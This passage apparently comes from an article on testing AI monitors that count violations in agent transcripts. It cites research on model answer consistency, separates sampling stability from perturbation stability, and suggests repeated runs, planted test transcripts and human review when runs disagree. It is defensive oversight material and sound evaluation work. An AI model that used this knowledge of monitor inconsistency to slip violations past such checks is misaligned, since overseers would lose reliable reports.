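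A monitor that counts correctly once may give a different count when it reads the same transcript again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every group. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

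These figures don't carry over directly to monitors. The researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas agent transcripts are mostly text. But the gap is a good reason to run each planted transcript several times. If a monitor's count is right on 90% of single runs and its errors are independent, it will be right on all four runs for only 66% of transcripts. If it is instead right on all four for nearly 90% of transcripts, its errors mostly fall on the same transcripts each time.

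Testing a monitor on variants of a prompt matters as well as repeating the same prompt. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes *sampling stability*, how consistent a model's choices are when it gets the same prompt again, from *perturbation stability*, how consistent its behaviour is when irrelevant details change. To test a monitor's perturbation stability, the tester could rename the agent, change the customers' names or swap two unrelated steps, none of which should affect the count. Ghafouri's judges gave the same verdict on 93.4% of repeated checks, which measures only sampling stability.

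On real transcripts, disagreement between runs is useful. When runs disagree on an answer, MagicSchool records it in a separate, lower-priority list. A company could do the same with counts. If three runs report 2, 3 and 4 violations and the policy calls for action at 3, a person should look at the steps on which the runs disagree.
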